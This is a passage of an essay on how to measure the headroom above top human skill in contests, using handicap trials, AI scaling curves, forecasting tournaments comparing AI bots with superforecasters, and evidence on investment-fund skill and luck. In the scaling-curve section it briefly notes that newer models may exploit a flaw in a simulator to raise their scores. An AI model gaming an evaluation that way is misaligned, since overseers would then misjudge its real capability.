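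Sports injuries are closer to random. *Captains vs. All-Stars* examines how basketball players perform without their leader, using games in which the team's captain or star gets hurt and an ordinary player comes on. This separates the leader's effect on teammates from the team's overall quality.

All of these studies compare one human leader with another. If every general were equally far from perfect play, the studies would find no effect from replacing one with another, however deep the contest was. Guess the Digit of Pi would fail every test of depth described so far, because no human player is reliably better than any other.

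### Handicap trials

The bottom of a skill chain is easier to find than the top. Mauboussin's quick test of whether an activity involves skill, quoted in *The Skill-Luck Continuum* (2021), a MetaFilter discussion, is whether you can lose on purpose. Business passes, since any chief executive could easily ruin a company on purpose. Getty and colleagues ran a more careful version with randomly assembled fantasy teams, which real players beat from 62% of the time in hockey to 95% in basketball. The basketball result puts real players almost three levels above random choice, but neither test shows how much better anyone could get.

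To measure headroom, researchers need a competitor better than the best people, or a way to calculate how well one could do. A handicap trial measures how large a disadvantage a stronger competitor can overcome, by taking away its resources until it wins only half the time. For example, if doubling a side's resources is worth one level, a side with three levels more skill should win half the time with one eighth of its opponent's resources.

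Handicap tests come closest to the question in the AI debate, which is about winning from a weak position. They also avoid a problem with equal contests, where a competitor that always wins could be five levels ahead or fifty. But each result applies only to the handicap tested. An AI that can run a shop with half the usual capital might be helpless without access to the bank account, and in a war there may be a ratio of forces beyond which no amount of skill helps.

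History is a poor guide to how often the weaker side wins. People remember the small armies that defeated large ones, and weak countries that saw no chance of winning may never have fought. Simulations of war and business can avoid both problems, because researchers can choose the handicaps in advance and record every result.

Even a fair trial gives only a lower bound on what skill can overcome, since a better player could overcome more. For example, titotal easily won games against Stockfish when it played without a queen. Going by Kaufman's estimate for Leela, taking those wins as the limit would have been wrong by more than 1,300 rating points.

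### Scaling curves

A scaling curve shows how results change as an AI system gets more computation, or as newer models replace older ones. Lantz and colleagues proposed a similar curve for games, using increasingly elaborate strategies instead of AI systems. If results keep improving well past the best human score, the contest has at least that much room for improvement beyond human play.

The choice of opponent can make the curve flatten even when models are still improving. Suppose each new model is one level better than the last, and all of them play a human team as good as the first model. Their win rates will be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Each model would beat its predecessor 73% of the time, but the last few seem to have stopped improving because they already win almost every match against the human team. Researchers therefore need to match neighboring generations against each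 other, as well as against people.

When the curve really flattens, the models may have reached the skill ceiling, or they may all share a weakness. If every model learned about business from the same books and articles, they could all stop near the level of those authors. More computation won't supply facts that nobody has collected. A plateau is therefore much weaker evidence about a contest's depth than a rise, which shows that better play was possible.

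A rise in scores can also be misleading. Newer models may have been trained on more material about the test, or have learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. They may also cost more to run, in which case part of the improvement comes from a larger budget.

### Ceiling estimates

The remaining approach is to calculate how well a perfect predictor could do and compare the best existing predictor with it. Martin and colleagues state the limit in terms of R², the share of the variation in results that a prediction explains:

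maximum R² = 1 − (variance that remains once skill is known) / (total variance).

"Skill" here means any lasting quality of a person or product. If knowing skill perfectly still leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, that 40% is irreducible error, and no forecast based on skill can have an R² above 0.6.

Depth is hard to estimate because nobody can observe skill perfectly. Martin and colleagues used 852 million Twitter posts to try to predict how many times people would share a link. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts with the most complete data. How widely people had shared the user's earlier posts predicted this almost as well as all the other information combined. They took this as a sign that much of the unexplained variation was chance, though they accepted that new data or a better model might explain more. It could also mean that the other information they tried was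 the wrong kind.

An earlier Twitter study made predictions that were very accurate on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. Martin and colleagues treat this too as evidence of real randomness, but accurate averages show only that a forecaster is honest about uncertainty, which might still be reducible. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be right on average, even if a robot with a high-speed camera could predict each toss.

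Martin and colleagues also built a simulated network of seven million users, in which they knew exactly how likely each link was to spread. With perfect knowledge, they could predict much better than anyone has on the real Twitter, but even small errors in judging a link's appeal substantially lowered the best achievable accuracy. Unlike the other methods, a simulation like this can produce an upper limit on prediction, but that limit applies only where the simulation's assumptions hold.

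The accuracy of the best predictor so far gives a lower bound on how predictable a real contest is, and its lead over the best human forecasters gives a lower bound on how far human forecasting can be improved on. Prediction is only part of competing, though, and a player may be able to control something that nobody can forecast, as in pinball.

### A trial nobody has run

The most direct test would be to put successive generations of AI in charge of similar organizations and see whether the newer ones keep doing better, but no one appears to have tried this. Researchers could recruit several hundred small businesses of one type, such as online shops, and sort them into groups with similar sales. In each group, one shop would keep its human manager, and the researchers would randomly assign the others to AI models of different generations. Every manager would have the same cash, tools and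 permitted actions.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose luck makes the yearly profits of similar shops vary by 30%. Researchers would then need about 140 shops per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement from one generation to the next. Testing five generations and a human group would take about 840 shops, and detecting a 5% improvement would take four times as many. Higher profits would also not translate directly into levels, since the shops might hardly compete with one another.

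A long simulation with many sides, in which the models trade, negotiate and fight, would measure levels directly. Researchers could replay each starting position with the models in different seats, so that every model played both the rich country and the poor one. Tournament bridge uses a similar method, in which different pairs play the same cards so that nobody benefits from being dealt better ones. About 130 independent games would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-level difference between two generations of models. Researchers could also use the simulation as a handicap trial by giving the older model extra territory or money until it broke even.

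The same models should also play a game known to be deep, such as Go, under the same limits on time and computation. If newer models keep improving at Go but not at running shops or simulated countries, it becomes more plausible that those tasks have a low skill ceiling, although scarce feedback could produce the same pattern. If they don't improve at Go either, the models don't differ enough in skill for the trial to measure depth, and a flat result for the shops would be almost no evidence about the depth of business.

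## How close are the best forecasters to the limit of what can be predicted?

Nobody has put successive generations of AI in charge of matching companies or armies, but people and AI systems already compete regularly at forecasting, which is one part of strategy. A leader choosing between two plans has to predict where each will lead, and predictions are easy to score once the outcome is known. If the best human forecasters are near the limit of what can be predicted, even a far more intelligent rival would predict only slightly better than they do, though it might still be better at inventing plans and carrying them out.

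### The Brier score and its floor

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

A perfect forecaster doesn't score zero. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, in the sense that nobody could make a better estimate from the available information. The perfect forecaster says 10%, which scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The average is

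0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

That 0.09 is irreducible error. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the floor, and the second is what the forecaster's own mistakes add to it. That addition can be small. Someone who says 20% when the true probability is 10% has overestimated the risk by a factor of two, but their expected score is 0.10 instead of 0.09. It would take about 144 independent questions of this kind for the difference to reach two standard errors.

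A tournament measures only the sum of the two terms. An average of 0.10 could come from a perfect forecaster facing hard questions or a mediocre one with easy questions. The simplest way to show that a forecaster could improve is to find someone who did better on the same questions.

### A prediction about prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuasion. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but think most of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting is irreducible.

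The blogger Scott Alexander usually disagrees with them, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that people can mistake a human limit for a natural one. Its best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. So a long plateau among human experts doesn't prove that they have reached the limit of what can be predicted. But the example may not carry over to forecasting elections, because a protein's shape depends mostly on its chemistry, which researchers can already study, while an election can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

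### ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that political experts forecast little better than chance. He later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better. His Forecasting Research Institute now runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and similar websites, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

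*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 that lead had disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

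In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) concludes that the best forecasters do much better than guesswork but fall far short of omniscience. On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who always said 50% would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100. By October, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

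A score of 100 requires omniscience, so the gap between 68.9 and 100 doesn't show how much forecasters could improve. Ignoring difficulty adjustments, the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would get the same score if each of those probabilities were about 11%. The 31-point gap could therefore be mostly bad forecasting or entirely irreducible error.

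The human side of the comparison is also out of date. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, complains in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, but here they worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical correction, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

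Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people working in teams, so AI tying with individuals who forecast alone in 2024 doesn't refute it. They could still reasonably defend the prediction even if AI clearly won on ForecastBench.

### Copying the crowd

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. An AI system could do fairly well by repeating that price, which already combines the opinions of many people. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and Good Judgment cites this as a reason to doubt that the leading systems forecast independently.

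In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much each of 527 entries added to the market price. 442 of them did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entrants because it uses the market price on the due date, which is more accurate than the price they saw.

ForecastBench also ran its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9. Most models therefore got nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and their own reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

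The objection is weaker for the two entries that matter most. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, both well above the copying score. Each beat the market price when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that individual tests are justified because other people had singled out these entries before the analysis. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that it looked about right. Both results therefore measure how much a forecaster can add to the crowd's opinion.

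These scores are comparable only on the same date, because ForecastBench rescales the index as the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters scored 80.3 in April, and their score then fell by almost five points even though their forecasts hadn't changed.

If the best forecasters can reliably improve on market prices, those prices are not at the limit of what can be predicted. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives another example of forecasters doing better than a market. On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races earned an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, and a Republican win would have widened the gap.

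However, the sixteen races are weaker evidence than they seem. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about three quarters of the gap. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A national swing moves many races together, so these results are closer to one good forecast than to three independent ones.

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions with the market's. The AI matched the market, whose prices were among the main sources it listed in its explanations. Good Judgment says its superforecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut before the September 2025 meeting, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

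### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer comparison. Its ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions in the same season as the ten best bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares how much probability each team gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did.

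| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. The bots improved a lot between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from spring to summer is too small to be meaningful.

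Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The Pros also had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which would put them more than half a level ahead if each question counted as one contest. The average was close because the bots won by larger margins on the questions they won.

The data cannot show that the two teams are equally good. In spring, the Pros led by 1.25 points on 99 questions. If that were their true lead, it would take about 840 questions for it to reach two standard errors. The Pros may also not be the strongest opponents. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and says that the leading AI companies have not accepted its invitation to a direct contest.

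Metaculus also runs open tournaments called the Metaculus Cups. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* reports that in 2025 a bot from the company Mantic finished eighth in one cup and fourth in the next, where it beat a weighted average of all the human forecasts. In the spring 2026 cup, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

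A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and the Preseen bot that came third in the spring was 40th.

### Why a tie fits both views

We should expect AI systems to tie with the best human forecasters in 2026 whether those forecasters are close to the limit of what can be predicted or far from it. If they are close, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop, perhaps slightly ahead. But a steadily improving AI would also be level with them for a while as it passed them on the way to a more distant limit.

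Alexander thinks future results will matter more than current ones. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, he would take more seriously the idea that the human level is special in other skills, such as persuasion and research. If it goes far beyond them, he would conclude that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about forecasting and that we should worry about AI surpassing people elsewhere too. In July 2026, he expected good evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two. By November, he had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI equaled or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions.

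A plateau might be weaker evidence than he expects, because the AI systems may share a weakness, such as relying on the same news and prediction markets. Human forecasters also use AI, as de Neufville notes. If the Pros improve by adopting the tools that make the bots better, the score could stay near zero for years while both become much more accurate. A clean test needs forecasters who work without AI and a measure of absolute accuracy on comparable questions.

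There are signs that individual forecasters, at least, haven't reached the limit of what can be predicted. If they all gave the true probability, their forecasts would be identical and averaging them wouldn't help. In spring 2026, the best Metaculus bot scored −4.51 against the Pros alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is noisy, but it suggests that each bot made errors that the others partly canceled. Some errors also have mundane causes, and de Neufville mentions bots that can't open web pages that people read easily.

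Errors that consistently run in the same direction also suggest that forecasters could do better, since they could correct for them. A study of about a million questions and contracts found that crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased on some very important subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). AI may be one of those subjects. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, that year. One surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasts are biased.

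### How far ahead anyone can see

Most questions in the tournaments cover the next few months, when forecasting is easiest. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell toward chance about five years ahead. This fits the chaos argument, but scarce feedback could also explain it.

Forecasting accuracy depends on the subject as well as the time horizon. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions about AI from 2021. The technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then develop into agents, but the political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't. This is one forecaster's record, but it fits the idea that technological trends are easier to extrapolate than political ones.

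In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran one of the best tests of whether cleverer analysis improves social prediction. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each family covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models predicted only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

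The 160 teams tried different methods, so they are unlikely to have all missed an easy improvement. But the result is only a limit on what anyone could learn from that data, and children's lives may be more predictable with better data. The data contained more variables than families, so even a real pattern could be hard to separate from coincidence. It also ended six years before the outcomes, so it lacked later signs of a coming eviction that a social worker might notice on monthly visits.

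Extra variables added little to a simple prediction, as in the Twitter study by Martin and colleagues. The two studies suggest that a better reasoner with the same records gains little. They are weaker evidence about a competitor that can collect better records, such as a large company or an intelligence agency.

Competition can also make outcomes harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that designing a contest to be fair makes it hard to predict, so even a large relative improvement in forecasting looks small in absolute terms. This can happen in elections even if nobody designs them to be close. If each party changes its platform whenever it falls behind, many races will end up near 50–50, where even a perfect forecaster would get a Brier score close to 0.25.

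### What a better forecast is worth

Whether a small gain in accuracy matters depends on the decision. Suppose a storm has an 8% chance of closing a company's port. A closure would cost $10 million and protection against it costs $1 million, so protection is worth buying only if the chance is above 10%. A forecaster who says 12% leads the company to buy it and waste $200,000 on average. A forecaster who says 2% is less accurate, with a worse expected Brier score, but leads the company to correctly decide against buying it.

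Improving the forecast from 2% to 8% would be worth nothing here, while improving it from 12% to 8% would be worth $200,000. A general with only one line of retreat gains nothing from a better estimate of whether it is safe, but a trader who makes thousands of small bets can profit from a tiny edge.

Strategy also depends on questions that the tournaments rarely include. A government choosing a policy wants to know what will happen with and without it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts in November 2026. Cause and effect is harder still, because nobody can observe the outcomes of both choices. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building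 civilizations, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

Even without better judgment, AI has an advantage because it can answer far more questions. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the rate of common colds by 2040, a question that could take human superforecasters weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A planner who wanted to consider every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would need 1,024 forecasts, which would cost about $8,200 at $8 each.

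## What does beating the financial markets show?

Financial markets pay people for good forecasts, and the records of who earned the money are unusually good. Most professionals do badly. In 2025, 79% of the funds that pick shares in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500, an index of those shares, as Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

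That figure is poor evidence about depth, and *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) explains why. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. People who buy index funds, which hold every share, get that return too. The remaining investors, who choose which shares to buy, must therefore also average it, and any extra profit that one of them makes is another's loss. Even if they were all highly skilled, their average return would still fall behind the index by the amount of the fees. A better test of skill is whether the same people keep beating the market.

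### Do winning funds keep winning?

Ganti and colleagues count how many of the funds in the top half of their group in one year stayed there in every later year. If each year's result were a coin toss, 25% would stay there for two more years and 6.25% for four. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, about twice the share expected by chance. Of those in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there through 2025, slightly less than expected by chance.

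Funds' results aren't independent of each other, which can explain why these findings seem to contradict each other. About 196 funds from the 2021 group were still in the top half after 2022, but only 23 of those were after 2023. If each fund's result had been a matter of independent chance, about 98 would have been. Presumably many of the funds held similar shares, which did well one year and badly the next. Funds can therefore look skilled when the kind of shares they hold stays in fashion for three years, and unskilled when the fashion reverses.

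Ganti and colleagues also stress that none of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025. But if rankings depended only on luck, an average of 0.6 funds would have stayed, so zero would still have been the most likely result.

Bond funds show more persistence. Among funds that hold the high-interest bonds of riskier companies, 47% of the top quarter in the five years to 2020 were in the top quarter again in the next five, compared with 25% by chance. Some of these funds may simply have kept taking more risk than the others during years when risk paid well.

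Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to remove this kind of false persistence. He collected the records of 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed. Each January he sorted the funds into ten equal groups by the previous year's return, then followed the groups for a year. The top group then beat the bottom one by 0.67 percentage points a month, or about 8 points a year.

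Nearly half of that gap came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. The winning funds held more of these shares, mostly by accident. After Carhart allowed for momentum and three other simple patterns, the gap shrank to 0.28 points a month. Most of what remained came from unusually bad results in the bottom group, partly due to high costs. The best funds roughly earned back their costs.

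Even this persistence has since faded. Choi and Zhao (2020), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, repeated the analysis and found a gap of 0.75 points a month for Carhart's period, but 0.27 points for 1994 to 2018, too small to distinguish from zero. Returns to momentum itself were also lower in the later period. Traders who learned about the pattern may have competed its profits away, although a run of bad luck could have produced much the same results.

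### How much skill can noise hide?

Fama and French looked for skill in long records instead of comparing one year with the next. They measured the alpha of 3,156 funds between 1984 and 2006. A fund's alpha is its average return above that of a passive mix of shares with similar characteristics.

They first subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns to simulate an industry where every true alpha was zero. Then they drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and measured all the alphas again. They did this 10,000 times to see how good the luckiest funds and how bad the unluckiest ones would look if all funds were equally skilled.

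After fees, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank, so few managers had enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, the real funds' results were more spread out than luck alone would make them. The result for the fund at the 95th percentile was 2.04 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.68 in the simulations.

Fama and French then gave the imaginary funds different levels of skill and adjusted the spread until the simulations matched the real extremes. The best match was a spread in skill with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. About one fund in six would then add more than 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in 40 more than 2.5%. The typical error in measuring a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, so by the variance calculation used for baseball, skill makes up only about 12% of the variance in measured alphas. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck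 From Skill* cites research with a similar result, which attributes about 92% of the variation in fund performance to noise.

The estimate of 1.25% could be somewhat low because the method may miss some skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that a fund with 23 months of data could end up with only 11 in a simulation. Short records produce extreme results by chance, which overstates the role of luck and hides real skill. A rival method, which Kosowski and colleagues published in 2006, often finds skill where there is none. When Harvey and Liu corrected the first method, they found more evidence of skill than it had originally shown, but less than the rival method had.

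The information ratio measures how hard it is to see skill in one record. It is a fund's average yearly return above its benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. A fund that beats the index by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a ratio of 0.5. As the economist John Cochrane explains in his notes on Fama and French, luck gives an average over T years a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √T. The fund's expected lead reaches two standard errors after

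T = (2 / information ratio)² years.

The table also converts the ratio into levels by treating each year as one contest against the benchmark and assuming that results follow a bell curve.

| Information ratio | Years to reach two standard errors | Chance of beating the benchmark in one year | Levels above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 84% | 1.7 |
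| 2 | 1 | 98% | 3.8 |

A manager in the first row, with an edge of 1.25% and a standard deviation of 5%, would retire long before anyone could be confident of the edge. Searching for skill among many funds makes the problem worse, because even if none of the 3,156 funds had any skill, about 72 would pass the two-standard-error test by luck.

Making more independent bets helps. If each bet has the same small edge, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of bets per year. Checking the results monthly instead of yearly only splits the same record into smaller, noisier pieces.

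### Fast traders and slow investors

Day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day, make many quick bets, so their skill should be easier to detect. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used the complete records of the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, which identified every trader in 3.7 billion transactions. It ranked day traders by their returns in one year and measured how they did the next.

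In an average year about 450,000 people day-traded. Of the 277,000 who traded more than a small amount, about 20% made money after fees. But only about 4,000 people, less than 1% of all day traders, could reliably cover their costs, so most of each year's winners were probably lucky. The 500 traders with the best past results went on to earn 0.38% a day after fees on the money they day-traded, while the tens of thousands with past losses went on to lose 0.29% a day.

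This is strong evidence of a wide spread of skill, but weaker evidence of headroom. The same team had found earlier that individual investors in Taiwan lost the equivalent of more than 2% of the country's GDP each year, so the best day traders had plenty of weak opponents. These traders also did especially well in shares that are hard to value and around profit announcements. Barber and colleagues think the traders either reacted early to public news or had private information. Getting a tip from an insider is not a skill that would put someone higher on a skill chain.

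Private equity works much more slowly. A firm raises a fund, buys companies and sells them years later. Buyout funds buy established companies, and venture capital funds buy stakes in start-ups. Both can influence how their companies are run, so their work is closer to business strategy than share-picking is. Korteweg and Sorensen (2014), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, separated lasting differences between firms from the luck of individual funds and found that skilled firms outperform by 7–8% a year. That is several times the spread that Fama and French found among share funds. But luck affects results so much that a firm with top-quarter results may not have top-quarter skill.

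Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues found in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* that venture capital firms' performance has persisted from one fund to the next for three decades, while persistence among buyout firms has weakened. But investors have to choose a firm's next fund before the final results of the last one are known. When the researchers used only the results available at that point, they found little or no persistence for buyouts, but it remained for venture capital.

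Successful venture capital firms may keep succeeding partly because of their fame. Founders of promising start-ups often prefer money from a firm that backed a famous company, so one early success, even a lucky one, can give a firm first choice of later start-ups.

### Medallion

The best-known exception to the poor record of professional investors is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a secretive American firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), gives the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. The fees rose to 5% of the money in the fund plus 44% of the profits.

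*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes the finance professor Bradford Cornell's analysis of these figures. Before fees, Medallion had no losing years in 31. At its rate of return, $100 would have become about $400 million, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. An investor who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat government bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended up with only $331,288.

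Published figures for single years don't always agree. Whyte reports returns after fees of more than 29% in every year from 2010 to 2018, while Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25% for 2016, which would still be exceptional.

Medallion's lack of losing years doesn't rule out that it could just be the luckiest of thousands of funds. An unskilled fund that makes money in three years out of four, as the stock market roughly does, has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of making money 31 years in a row.

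The size of the returns does rule out luck. Cornell's $400 million implies a compound return of 63% a year, and the gap between that and the 66% average implies a standard deviation of about 30 points in yearly returns. The standard error of a 31-year average is then 30/√31, or about 5.4 points. The stock market averaged about 11%, so Medallion beat it by about ten standard errors, which luck could not produce among any realistic number of funds. Medallion's information ratio was about 1.8, which puts it 3.3 levels above the market in a one-year contest.

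The edge on each trade may have been tiny. Robert Mercer, who once helped run the firm, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades, which is an edge of 0.03 of a level. If the trades were independent and of equal size, the expected lead of wins over losses would reach two standard errors after about 17,800 trades, or a year of trading at 70 trades a day.

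Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook how much Medallion could borrow, and how cheaply. Borrowing can turn a 10% return into a much larger one, but it also magnifies losses, so it barely changes the information ratio. Borrowing therefore helps explain the size of Medallion's returns, but not their reliability. Campbell Harvey, of Harvey and Liu, suspects that Medallion trades at very low cost, and notes that its staff rarely leave, which keeps its methods secret.

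One such fund is enough to refute the claim that nobody can beat the market by skill. For 30 years, the fund exploited patterns in prices better than thousands of well-paid professionals did. Anyone who inferred from the records of ordinary funds that investing was close to its skill ceiling would have been wrong.

Medallion is much weaker evidence that brilliant people can beat any market. In 2018 it made 76%, while Renaissance's two funds for outside investors made 8.5% and 3.2%. Those funds use different strategies, and Simons has agreed that they do less well. Even at Renaissance, remarkable results seem to depend on a particular kind of trading, with many short-lived bets and quick feedback. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Medallion is really a technology business, which should be compared with high-speed trading firms instead of ordinary funds. Since the firm explains so little,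 outsiders can't tell how much of its success comes from better reasoning and how much from better data, faster machines or an early start.

### Skill that disappears from the returns

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't reflect all available information if information costs money. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to pay for the research. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to study a company and a trader can invest $50 million before moving the price. Pricing errors smaller than 2% then aren't worth correcting. So there should always be some reward for skill in a market, and the reward should shrink as research gets cheaper.

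Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained in 2004 why investors might never see that reward, in a model that Fama and French summarize and dispute. A skilled manager attracts money. As the fund grows, investing well gets harder, because large purchases push up prices and the manager runs out of good ideas. Investors keep adding money until they expect the fund to do no better than the market after fees.

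Suppose one fund manager can beat the market by 6% and another by 3% when investing a small sum. Each additional billion dollars lowers either fund's return by one percentage point, and both charge a 1% fee.

| | Better manager | Weaker manager |
|---|---|---|
| Edge on a small sum | 6% | 3% |
| Size at which investors stop adding money | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Return above the market, before the fee | 1% | 1% |
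| Return above the market, after the fee | 0% | 0% |
| Yearly gain from trading | $50 million | $20 million |

A researcher who compared the two managers' returns would find no difference and no persistence, although one manager is twice as good at finding trades. The returns are identical even before fees, so differences in skill could be much larger than the 1.25% spread estimated by Fama and French suggests.

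Fama and French raise two good objections to the model. After costs, the average dollar in the funds they studied earned 0.8% to 1% a year less than a comparable passive investment, so investors leave far too much money with bad managers. Also, in the model all active investors beat the market before costs, which is impossible because their gains and losses must cancel out. Both objections count against the model as a description of the whole industry, but money flowing to the best managers could still erase their visible advantage. The model also helps explain why private equity is different. Private equity firms raise funds several years apart, and *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* notes that money therefore can't flow freely to the best of them.

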